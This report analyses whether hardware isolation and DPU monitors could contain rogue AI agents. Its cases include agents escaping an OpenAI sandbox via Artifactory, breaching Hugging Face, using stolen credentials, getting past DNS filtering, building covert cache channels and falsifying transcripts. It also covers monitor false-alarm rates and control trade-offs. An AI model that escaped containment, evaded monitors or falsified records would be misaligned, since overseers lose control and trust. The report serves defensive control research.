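| Second route out, 8–10 July | Outside connections and the agents' written reasoning | The rule on package sites, or a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning | The monitor existed but did not run on these evaluations | 11 days |
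| Attack, 11–13 July | Traffic to and from Hugging Face | The rule on package sites | No | 8 days |
| Break-in at OpenAI, 19 July | An alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | Such use stops the run | The alert existed, but staff had to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

### What a control on the exit could have cut off

The best evidence for a control outside the agents' machines comes from 9 July. An agent had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox, so it might have been able to switch off protections there. When it tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's network controls still blocked it. The agent got out through Artifactory, which had permission to connect.

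If a DPU on Artifactory's own connection had allowed traffic only to listed package sites, it would probably have refused the agents' request for the first outside page they reached on 8 July. That page belonged to a public bug tracker, which would not have been on the list. The DPU would have needed only to check the address, without recognising an attack, and the refusal would have come three days before Hugging Face lost its first credentials. Agents later took control of Artifactory, but this would not have let them change a rule on a separate processor.

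However, an AI company might reasonably put Hugging Face on the allowlist, because researchers download models and datasets from it. The rule would then have to permit downloads and refuse uploads, like the read-only GitHub rule in NVIDIA's OpenShell tutorial. Even then, some private data might have come back through permitted downloads. But the agents also relied on relay services elsewhere on the internet, which the allowlist would have blocked.

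The DPU would also have had to be in the right place. Sentry usually sits between the agent's machine and the model, where much of the traffic in this attack would have looked like an agent fetching packages from an approved internal server. A proxy that read each request might have detected an outside address in it, but a rule that checked only the destination would have let the request through. OpenAI would have had to guard Artifactory's connection to the internet as well to be sure of blocking the traffic.

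A DPU on one exit would have left others open, because Artifactory was not the only way out. On 26 May, agents also reached Hugging Face through WebCache, a service that gave some research workloads controlled access to web content. On 19 July, agents that had gained cloud credentials created new connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. On 20 July, OpenAI had to restrict WebCache, block Artifactory and prevent anyone from creating such connections.

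Containment independent of the host would have mattered most on 19 July. Less than three hours after the 12:03 alert, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. They then took over the machine beneath their container and created an administrator account. Automatically quarantining every affected machine when the alert fired could have prevented these steps. This is the clearest point in the timeline where an automatic stop would have limited the damage, although a stop within an hour would have been early enough.

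A network control such as a DPU that examines packets also has an advantage over monitors that read an agent's own record of its work, because it does not have to rely on that record. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, for example by making one command look like another. However, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

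### Weeks of delay

Forty days passed between the agents' first internet access and OpenAI's first intervention. Taking Artifactory offline accounted for at most the last five and a half hours, so faster hardware that did it in ten milliseconds would have shortened the whole period by less than one per cent. Almost all the time went into noticing what the agents were doing and deciding to stop them.

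Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. More sensors might have helped with the signs it missed, but they would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when on-call staff let the run continue even though responders had found the message board. A DPU that could quarantine an agent in a millisecond would have helped that day only if someone had ordered the quarantine or a rule had triggered it.

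NVIDIA could fairly reply that automatic rules exist to take such decisions away from tired or overconfident staff, but somebody still has to write the rules and leave them switched on. ExploitGym's tasks require agents to attack software, so suspicious behaviour was part of the assigned work. OpenAI says it had turned off its production safeguards because they would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. Staff who saw no need to stop the run on 27 June might well have set Sentry to log suspicious behaviour instead of blocking it.

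Behaviour-based rules are also hard to write for this kind of attack. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that installing a package, looking up a credential and making an outside request each look ordinary, and the breach is visible only in the sequence. In this case, the steps were also spread across many agents. One found the Hugging Face logins and others used them, so a monitor that judged each agent separately could have missed the connection. Quarantining one agent would not have removed what it had already posted for the others.

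The pace of the attack is another reason to doubt that milliseconds mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events. Spread evenly over two days, those events would have been about ten seconds apart. At that rate, a quarantine that took one second instead of ten milliseconds would have had about a one in ten chance of letting through one more event. The real activity surely came in bursts, but the most damaging steps were minutes or hours apart.

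Software might also have been enough to stop the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day beforehand. This estimate favours the monitor, because OpenAI had improved it at recognising this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert would also have needed a better response than the one in June. OpenAI strengthened its containment two months before NVIDIA announced Sentry. When it closed the routes on 20 July, it moved all the workloads in that research environment into microVMs and denied them outbound access at first, and it later removed Artifactory from the environment.

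Boitano's cautious wording is therefore defensible. If OpenAI had used the platform from the spring, put a strict list of allowed destinations on every exit and blocked all other traffic, the attack on Hugging Face would probably have failed, mainly because of the list and its placement. The speed of Sentry's quarantine would have mattered only if an agent had got past the list.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

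In July, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had broken out of a testing space that was supposed to be isolated, according to The Straits Times. Green considers these incidents similar to OpenAI's.

A hardware monitor on a DPU, with its own copy of the network policy, could have blocked the traffic if the policy was correct and the sandbox failed to apply it. If the policy itself allowed traffic that Anthropic meant to forbid, the DPU would have forwarded that traffic too, however fast it ran. Attestation would not have caught the mistake either, because the mistaken policy would have been the approved one.

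A control on separate hardware therefore protects against a mistaken policy only if its own policy is written independently. For example, one team could configure the evaluation while another wrote the DPU's list of permitted destinations without copying the first team's settings. The two policies would sometimes disagree, and each disagreement would either reveal a mistake or block legitimate work until someone resolved it.

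### The incident of 20 September

Two months after the Hugging Face breach, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the internet through a gap in the network filtering. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the agent was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post, searching only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but a web proxy blocked the request. It then reached the chatbot through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into addresses. After a test question got through, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and the other four asked how to search or reach the web.

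The proxy worked as an inline control should, but it didn't cover the DNS traffic. A DPU that copied the proxy's rules would have had the same gap. A DPU that allowed access only to the stored web pages could have closed the gap, but only if it also controlled the DNS server's connection to the internet. As with Artifactory, the agent's own machine may have sent only a permitted request to an internal service.

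OpenAI responded much faster than in the summer. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, which left staff unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity was false. If this alert was that severe, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

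Enforcement was the slowest part this time, so a second way to stop the run, on independent hardware, might have saved more than two hours. It would not have needed to act within milliseconds, because the alert alone took up to 15 minutes. Without waiting for new hardware, OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had tested the fix.

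## What does hardware isolation leave exposed?

OpenAI's two layers of blocking help because an agent that gets past one still has to defeat the other. A monitor on a separate processor offers an independent layer in hardware, with a conditional guarantee:

If the separate hardware and its firmware, management system and policy are all sound, controlling the host does not give control of the monitor.

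Security controls on a BlueField card can withstand a compromised host operating system only while the card, its software and its management are secure. Vendors sometimes leave out this condition. Akamai's *Protecting AI Factories*, which promotes security software for these cards, calls the controls "immune" to a compromised host operating system.

Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers only who controls the monitor. An agent can still misuse access its operator gave it, leak data to other programs on the same chip, or feed the monitor false information. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry as a way to enforce predetermined boundaries, not as protection against every harmful behaviour.

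### Harm through permitted access

Suppose the sales-figures agent is allowed to send email from the company's account and edit the company's price list. It can email `report.csv` to a competitor or set every price to zero without leaving its sandbox. The requests go to approved servers with a valid login, so a DPU that checks only destinations and identities forwards them.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguishes containment, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, from "bounded authority", which determines what the agent may do there. CoSAI wants operators to tie each permission to the person or program the agent acts for, the action, the resource and the conditions. If one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's permissions should never be wider than the first's. Someone would have to write these rules, but a DPU could then enforce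 them if its proxy could read the requests and had the facts the rules depend on.

Operators also have reasons to keep giving agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do grows with agents' abilities and access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now grants that access routinely because its developers get more done with it.

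Email shows why better isolation does not remove the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* explains that an inbox contains text from strangers, holds private information and provides a way to send that information out. In an attack known as prompt injection, a stranger can put instructions in a message, and an agent that follows them may reply with private data. Letting the agent draft replies but not send them would make it safer but less useful.

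A hijacked agent can also misuse access that its user never meant to share. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a hijacking attack. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have controlled the computers available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time. The requests to those websites would have come from a genuine login, so a check on identity and destination would have allowed them.

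Some harm begins only after the agent has finished. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that adds malicious code to a software package in its project folder. The sandbox policy allows the agent to write there, but the user's editor may later run the package outside it.

Anthropic and NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* both suggest keeping passwords and keys in a proxy outside the agent. This stops the agent from copying them, but the agent can still use them through the proxy. For example, if the agent sends a request to set all prices to zero, the proxy will add the password as it would for any other request.

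The same NVIDIA design requires human approval for actions that change anything. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that users may habitually approve requests without reading them. It also advises operators to require approval each time an agent tries to do something its isolation rules forbid, such as opening a network connection. OpenShell falls short of this advice because its approval of a new destination lasts for the life of the sandbox. The guidance leaves wrong or manipulated output for the user to handle, so it does not address a false sales total that misleads a manager.

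### Green's question and the replies

Green asks whether sandboxing is enough to contain rogue agents, and says he is mostly assessing other people's arguments. His account gives reasons for doubt, since the agents escaped through Artifactory, a service they were allowed to use. When OpenAI rebuilt the server after the July crash, it did not patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. After breaking into Hugging Face, agents used stolen credentials to search the company's Slack for information about their own evaluation and its grader. Green also points to similar incidents at Anthropic and Google.

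These events support a general argument against relying on sandboxes alone. An agent usually needs some outside service to do useful work, even if only a source of software packages. The programs that handle that connection have flaws, and capable agents can find them. A DPU adds a barrier that an agent on the host can't remove, but it still has to let traffic for the permitted service through.

Others reply that OpenAI's sandbox was a poor one. The chief executive of Coder, a software company, argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that the attack would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew such escapes were possible and failed to take basic measures. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose comments appear in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier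 AI Models From Live Internet*, considers sandboxing harder than the public thinks but still tractable.

The replies fit OpenAI's case well, since the shared login and the missing list of package sites were ordinary mistakes, but they do not show that isolation is enough. The scoring scheme that Coder's chief executive recommends has seven layers, and separating the agent from the host is only one. Credentials and limits on the agent's actions are scored separately. A better sandbox would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not stop an agent from deleting models if its operator had given it a login with permission to do so.

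Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI eventually removed the internet connection from frontier training. The models now browse a stored copy of the web. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, the system still keeps some outside connections because staff need them to run and monitor experiments.

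An air gap (complete physical separation from the internet) would remove those connections too. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that research teams would then have to work at data centres around the world, and he questioned whether the extra security would be worth it. An agent that answers customers' email could not work behind an air gap.

### Leaks through shared hardware

A DPU has its own cores and memory, but the agents it monitors often share a processor with each other. Separate virtual machines on that processor can share caches and compete for resources, which affects how quickly each one runs. Two cooperating programs can use these effects as a covert channel, an unintended way to communicate. The data does not cross the network card, so a monitor there can't block it.

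OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported in October 2026 that agents testing the company's defences had escaped from virtual machines and communicated between virtual machines through shared hardware. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that the agents were helped by having source code and configuration details, and that in most of the communication tests OpenAI pointed them to the channel or gave them a protocol. Most of the channels were slow and hard to exploit. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

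The underlying weakness has been known since at least 2017, when, according to Tom's Hardware, researchers demonstrated a covert channel between two Amazon virtual machines that was fast enough to carry a remote login session. OpenAI's tests suggest that agents can now build such channels themselves, at least when asked to.

Even a slow channel can leak a small secret. At an assumed rate of one kilobit per second, a 32-byte key takes about a quarter of a second to send, while a one-gigabyte database takes about 93 days. An agent with no network access could pass the key to a neighbour that has access, and the neighbour could hide it in permitted traffic.

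Giving each agent a dedicated machine prevents leaks through a shared processor, but not through services that several machines use. Two of the channels in OpenAI's tests relied on shared storage and on a store of certificates in its offline web system. Agents on separate machines could still use such channels if their machines shared those services.

Dedicated machines are also expensive. At AWS's limit of five sandboxes per virtual processor, a machine with 64 virtual processors could hold 320 sandboxes if it had enough memory. Giving each sandbox its own machine would require 320 machines, many of them idle while their agents waited for the model.

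An operator could reduce the cost by giving each customer or project its own machine. This protects customers from one another, but agents on the same project could still communicate. Guillotine's separate cores protect the hypervisor from such leaks, but they would not by themselves separate two agents that shared the model cores.

### The monitor as a target

A monitor needs extensive access, and an attacker who takes it over gets the same access. The host memory that Argus reads can contain passwords, customer data and private messages from every workload on the machine, so a flaw in Argus could expose more data than an escape from one agent's sandbox would.

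Argus requires the host's IOMMU to run in pass-through mode, which also applies to other devices that the host's kernel manages. The IOMMU might then no longer keep a compromised disk controller, for example, out of the rest of the host's memory. Installing Argus therefore adds an independent monitor but removes some of the host's protection against faulty or hostile devices.

The table shows what an attacker could do after taking over each part of the control system.

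| Component | Access it needs | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Argus | The host's memory | Read secrets from every workload and suppress alerts |
| Tower | Decrypted requests and replies | Read prompts and passwords, alter replies and let forbidden requests through |
| Credential proxy | The passwords and keys that agents use | Copy the secrets or use them |
| Network switch on the card | All traffic through the card | Open blocked routes or cut off harmless work |
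| Management system | The software and policies on many cards | Replace monitors or policies on all of them |

Tower can read encrypted traffic only because the agents' machines trust its certificates. An attacker who stole the private key that signs those certificates could impersonate websites to those machines. Operators can limit this damage by exempting sensitive services from decryption, but then Tower can't inspect the content of that traffic.

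An agent could also attack Tower directly with hostile input. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression library, that affects Envoy. Tower uses Envoy, but whether it was vulnerable depends on its version and settings. A proxy on separate hardware can still inherit flaws from the ordinary software it runs.

Monitors on the host have similar problems. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found flaws that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, and that the evaluators had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

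Firmware and management interfaces have also had vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's security bulletins have described authorisation flaws in BlueField's management interface that could let a local attacker change the card's configuration. Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets staff restart the machine or update its firmware remotely. It runs separately from the host's operating system but can still be attacked. In June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed a login bypass in AMI's MegaRAC, widely used firmware for these controllers, as a flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

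Argus also depends on a management system. In NVIDIA's deployment guide, Argus is installed through the DOCA Platform Framework, which uses Kubernetes to manage the cards. The setup puts the cards in zero-trust mode, which removes the host's administrative access to them, and includes a step to check that this mode is on. An agent that controls the host then can't simply reconfigure the card, but an attacker with the management system's credentials might be able to replace Argus on many machines at once. This danger is realistic, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring sensors in July. Operators should keep such credentials off the agents' machines and put the management system on a separate network.

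Buyers can't easily judge whether all this software is sound. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Mickens says companies have understandable reasons to keep their sandbox designs private, but that a system's problems are more likely to be found when more people examine it. The same tension applies to a DPU's firmware, and attestation does not resolve it.

Secrecy about the monitor is a weak defence. Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA DOCA Software Framework Offers Agentless Runtime Threat Detection with Zero Overhead* repeats the claim that attackers cannot see Argus even while they are compromising a system. Argus runs no process on the host, but the card appears in the host's device list, where NVIDIA's guide tells administrators to find its identifier. An agent could therefore suspect that a monitor was present, even if it could not tell when Argus would next scan.

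### The semantic gap

A monitor that reads memory from outside has to interpret the bytes. Peter Chen and Brian Noble named this problem the semantic gap in 2001. Security rules refer to processes, files and users, but a monitor below the operating system reads only raw memory, and the operating system determines how that memory represents those things.

Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum explained in 2003 why it might still be worth placing a monitor outside the system it watches. A network monitor is harder for an intruder to disable than one inside the host, but it reveals much less about what the host is doing. They put their monitor in the hypervisor, outside the guest, and had it interpret the guest's memory, a technique they called virtual machine introspection. Argus makes a similar tradeoff by running on a separate card.

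*SoK: Introspections on Trust and the Semantic Gap* (2014), a survey by Bhushan Jain and colleagues, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the problem. The weak form is the engineering task of finding and decoding the kernel's records when nobody has tampered with them. Argus does this with a memory map that matches the kernel version. The strong form arises when an attacker controls the kernel and can change the records to mislead the monitor. The survey found that much of the progress in introspection had come from trusting the guest's operating system again, which introspection was meant to avoid.

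The same difficulty weakens the hardware guarantee, because any decision based on what Argus reads in the host's memory puts the host's kernel back in the trusted computing base.

Argus's coverage has gaps even without an attacker. NVIDIA has tested Argus only with KVM-based hypervisors, and Argus supports Kata Containers only if the operator enables NVIDIA DPU support. An operator who moved agents from ordinary containers to Kata for stronger isolation could lose part of that coverage by overlooking the setting. Running the agent in a TEE would create a larger gap.

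### What the network path avoids

A network monitor avoids much of the semantic gap because public standards define the format of packets and web requests. The host's kernel can't freely rearrange their fields, since the receiving server could no longer parse them. An agent may falsify its local records of where it is sending a file, but the packet needs a usable destination address to arrive.

This advantage is smaller for checks on content, because an agent can encrypt a file before putting it in a web request. Checks on which process sent a packet need Argus, so they again depend on the host's memory. The network path also doesn't show what a local script does between requests, such as deleting the host's only copy of a file.

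WWT says Argus can gather metadata about InfiniBand traffic on each machine even though the traffic does not cross BlueField-4. The metadata could help detect an unusual transfer, but the DPU cannot block packets that do not pass through it. NVIDIA has introduced BlueField Astra, which uses dedicated connections to let the DPU manage the ConnectX-9 cards in the same machine. Operators can then control those cards from outside the host, and the cards and their connections become part of the trusted computing base.

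A DPU could also compare the packets leaving the host with the host's own connection records. If a connection carrying packets was missing from the records, someone might have altered them. Short connections would sometimes cause the same mismatch by ending before Argus scanned, so an operator would need other evidence before treating a mismatch as tampering.

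## How often would an automatic stop hit harmless work?

If an operator quarantined an agent whenever its packets didn't match the host's records, some of the stops would interrupt harmless work. Such false stops can greatly outnumber correct ones even when the monitor is accurate, because harmful acts are rare.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's agents perform 10 million actions a day, such as running a command or sending a request, and 10 are harmful. A monitor detects 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. If every flag stops an agent, the monitor makes 9 correct stops a day and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one stop in a thousand is correct, even though the monitor classifies 99.9 per cent of actions correctly.

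The general formula is:

share of stops that are correct = h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the detection rate, and f is the false-alarm rate. When h is one in a million, the result depends almost entirely on f.

| False-alarm rate | False stops per day | Correct stops per day | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
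| 1 in 100,000 | About 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 9 in 10 million | About 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | About 1 every ten days | 9 | 99% |

For half the stops to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to fall by a factor of more than 1,000. Catching every harmful action would hardly help, since it would add only one correct stop a day.

People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to software that detects break-ins. He imagined a small office network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66 per cent of its alarms would be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be correct. He found that several detectors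 in published tests had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

Axelsson considered alarms that a person investigates, and expected operators to lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. An automatic stop interrupts work whether or not anyone believes the alarm, so staff who lose faith in the system have a stronger reason to switch it off.

The base rate can be much higher. METR estimates that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor that judged each agent once and caught 90 per cent of the attackers would have correctly stopped about 630 agents. Even if it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the rest, it would have made only about 100 false stops. An operator can therefore justify a much more sensitive rule in a test that asks agents to attack software than in an office where agents edit spreadsheets.

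### Published false-alarm rates

The best published figures come from software that reviews the actions of coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier for its coding agent, Claude Code. A fast filter first checks each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. A second stage then reasons about the same information for each flagged action before deciding whether to block it. The second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

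OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, a separate agent that checks the coding agent's actions outside its sandbox before they run. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it approved 99.1 per cent of the requests that users had approved. The other 0.9 per cent are not all false alarms, because users sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand.

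| Monitor | False alarms | Harmful cases missed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, fast filter only | 8.5% of harmless actions | 6.6% | 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff; 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions |
| Claude Code, both stages | 0.4% of harmless actions | 17% | The same data |
| Codex reviewer | At most 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 9.7% | OpenAI staff's requests in March 2026; synthetic cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions |
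| Claude Code on ambiguous tasks | 19.8% of harmless actions | 81% | 253 actions in an outside stress test |
| Detector of false claims of success | Half of all flags | 28% | Agent benchmarks, with the detector set to flag 10% of runs |

The rate of wrongful blocks depends heavily on the work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions in the stress test, whose designers deliberately placed permitted targets next to forbidden ones. These tasks were much harder than ordinary use, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's figure of 0.4 per cent. It does suggest that an operator whose agents often receive vague instructions should expect a higher rate.

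The last row comes from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which studies agents that claim to have completed a task when they haven't. The figures imply that about 7 per cent of the runs contained such a claim, and even with a base rate that high, half the flags were wrong.

A low false-alarm rate per action can still mean frequent interruptions. If errors are independent, an agent that makes 200 harmless tool calls at a rate of 0.4 per cent has about a 55 per cent chance of at least one false refusal. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a customer's team found refusals in roughly 10 per cent of its sessions, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false refusals alone would produce that share if the 0.4 per cent rate applied and a typical session had about 26 tool calls.

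Sandboxes can reduce the number of actions a monitor has to judge. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer denied 7 of the other 720. At 10 million actions a day, the same proportion would result in 7,000 denials a day, close to the total in the base-rate example.

All these monitors are software. NVIDIA's guide to Argus gives no false-alarm rate for any of its alerts.

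### Why accuracy takes time

A monitor can reduce false stops by waiting for more evidence, but a harmful agent keeps working in the meantime. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) introduced a method for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. A monitor using this method adds up the evidence from each action until the total is high enough to stop the agent or low enough to clear it.

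The evidence from one action is a logarithm:

evidence = ln(chance of this action if the agent is harmful / chance of it if the agent is harmless)

The unit of evidence is the nat, named after the natural logarithm. One nat multiplies the odds that the agent is harmful by about 2.72, and half a nat multiplies them by about 1.65. If harmful agents scan the network 20 times as often as harmless ones, a scan adds about 3 nats. An action that both kinds take equally often adds nothing, and an action that harmless agents take more often lowers the total.

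Let α be the chance of stopping a harmless agent and β the chance of clearing a harmful one. Wald's approximate thresholds are:

stop the agent when the total reaches ln((1 − β) / α)

clear the agent when the total falls to ln(β / (1 − α))

Suppose an operator accepts a 10 per cent miss rate and a false-stop probability of 1 in 1,000. The upper threshold is then 6.8 nats and the lower one −2.3. When the agent is harmful, the test ends at the upper threshold nine times in ten and at the lower one the rest of the time. *Sequential Hypothesis Test with Online Usage-Constrained Sensor Selection* (2016) derives the average total at the end of the test from these chances:

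0.9 × 6.8 − 0.1 × 2.3 ≈ 5.9 nats

If each action of a harmful agent provides an average of 0.5 nats of evidence, the test takes about 12 actions on average. For a false-stop probability of 1 in a million, the upper threshold rises to 13.7 nats, the average total to 12.1 nats and the average number of actions to about 24. These averages include harmful agents that the test wrongly clears, and correct stops alone take slightly longer.

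| Average evidence per action | Actions needed at 1 false stop in 1,000 | Actions needed at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | About 3 | About 6 |
| 0.5 nats | About 12 | About 24 |
| 0.05 nats | About 120 | About 240 |

The false-stop probability here is per complete test of one agent, so it can't be compared directly with the per-action rates in the earlier tables. With 100,000 such tests a day on harmless agents, a probability of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100 false stops a day, and 1 in a million would mean one every ten days.

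Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average. The operator can therefore shorten the wait only by accepting more errors or finding evidence that more clearly distinguishes harmful agents from harmless ones.

Enforcement hardware does neither, because it acts after the decision. If an agent takes one action every two seconds, 12 actions take 24 seconds, so cutting enforcement time from one second to ten milliseconds would shorten the whole wait from 25 seconds to about 24. A DPU could help more as a source of evidence. An unfamiliar program connecting to an unfamiliar server is more suspicious than either alone, so a monitor that combined the two signals could decide after fewer actions.

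Fast computation doesn't remove the wait either. The detector of false success claims takes 1.19 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 4,000 for a language model doing the same job, and it finds far more of the false claims. But it judges runs in which the agent has already claimed success. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures detection delay separately, as the share of steps a model completes before a correct alarm. A monitor that raises the alarm at the last step still counts as detecting the problem, but it may prevent very little.

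The calculation is also optimistic in several ways. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) shows that Wald's approximate thresholds do not strictly guarantee the stated error rates, partly because the last observation usually carries the total past the threshold. A more serious difficulty is that the test requires knowing how often harmful and harmless agents take each action. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) trains a monitor only on healthy runs, so it needs no examples of failure, and sets the alarm threshold to keep false alarms within a fixed budget. But such a monitor detects unusual behaviour, so an agent doing an unusual but permitted task could trigger it.

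Wald's test also assumes that an agent is either harmful or harmless throughout. If an agent works normally for hours and then goes wrong, the monitor has to detect the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studies this problem in language models that start making things up partway through a text. It finds the same tradeoff, in which allowing fewer false alarms increases the minimum delay before detection.

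An agent may also imitate normal work. *E-valuator* (2025), which applies sequential testing to scores for each step of an agent's work, points out that if successful and failed runs produce the same pattern of scores, no test based on those scores can do better than guessing. Similarly, a monitor that saw only the packets carrying `report.csv` could only guess if an authorised upload and a theft looked identical. And if a single action does the harm, such as sending a key, the monitor can't wait for later actions before deciding whether to stop the agent.

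### An alert for every new program

Argus raises a high-severity "Foreign Binary Executed" alert when a container runs a program that wasn't in its original image. This illustrates the base-rate problem, because coding agents compile and run new programs all day to test their work.

Suppose a company has 500 coding agents and each runs 40 newly compiled programs a day. If Argus detects them all, it raises 20,000 alerts a day. Even if one of the programs is malicious, 19,999 alerts are false. If each alert triggered a quarantine and staff took five minutes to review and release each agent, reviews would take about 1,670 hours a day, the work of more than 200 people.

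Like compiling, updating a tool is harmless work that may trigger the alert, because NVIDIA's guide says the alert also covers a program that differs from the version in the image. A separate high-severity alert covers new libraries, which many software packages install. The guide does not tell operators to quarantine an agent automatically for either alert, so these alerts would interrupt harmless work only if an operator connected one directly to a stop.

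Operators can narrow the rule to reduce false alarms. They can give Argus a list of hashes of approved programs and libraries, exclude containerised processes from monitoring, or use its alerts for more specific behaviour. Each option ignores some activity that could be harmful.

| Rule for stopping an agent | Harmless work it would still stop | Harm it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Runs any program that is not in the image | Compiling, testing and updating software | A malicious script run by the image's own Python |
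| Runs a program that is neither in the image nor on the approved list | Every new version of a program, since its hash changes | Misuse of an approved program such as `curl` |
| Runs a new program that contacts an unlisted server | A test that uses a new outside service | Damage to local files; a leak through a permitted server |
| Sends more than a set amount of data over one connection | Large backups and uploads | A stolen key or a short document |
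| Opens a reverse shell | Some remote debugging | A program that sends a file without taking remote commands |

If one harmless new program in 100 contacted an unlisted server, the third rule would reduce 20,000 alerts to about 200. It would still catch `sync`, the program that tries to send `report.csv` to an unfamiliar server. The reverse-shell rule would probably raise very few false alarms, but it would miss `sync`, which can send the file without receiving commands.

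Axelsson described the same trade-off in rules that recognise known attacks. A more general rule catches more variations of an attack but also flags more harmless activity. A determined attacker who knows a narrow rule can vary the attack to avoid it. Operators could therefore use several narrow rules for automatic stops and treat an alert from a broad rule as a reason to be more suspicious of other signals.

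### When to stop an agent

The number of false stops alone doesn't show whether a rule is worth using, because a false stop may cost much less than the harm a correct one prevents. The operator should stop an agent when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the agent is doing harm, H is the cost of the harm that a stop would prevent and C is the cost of stopping harmless work. Rearranging this gives a minimum probability:

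p > C / (C + H)

The value of p must account for the base rate. In the example with 10 million actions, p is 0.09 per cent after an alarm, even though the monitor wrongly flags only one harmless action in a thousand. H includes only harm that can still happen. If the agent has already sent the only secret it could reach, H may be close to zero and a stop achieves little.

A very large H can justify acting on weak evidence. If a stop would cost $50,000 and prevent the theft of model weights worth $100 million, the minimum probability is only 0.05 per cent, so an alarm that is correct 0.09 per cent of the time would justify the stop. This is the best argument for drastic automatic stops. However, an operator facing ten such thefts a day would do better to remove the agents' access to the weights than to make 10,000 stops a day.

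The rule needs estimates of p and H, and both are uncertain. C is also easy to underestimate, because repeated false stops may lead staff to weaken or disable the monitor. If the rule is sensitive, an attacker who can't steal from a company might still halt its work by planting text that makes its agents trigger the monitor.

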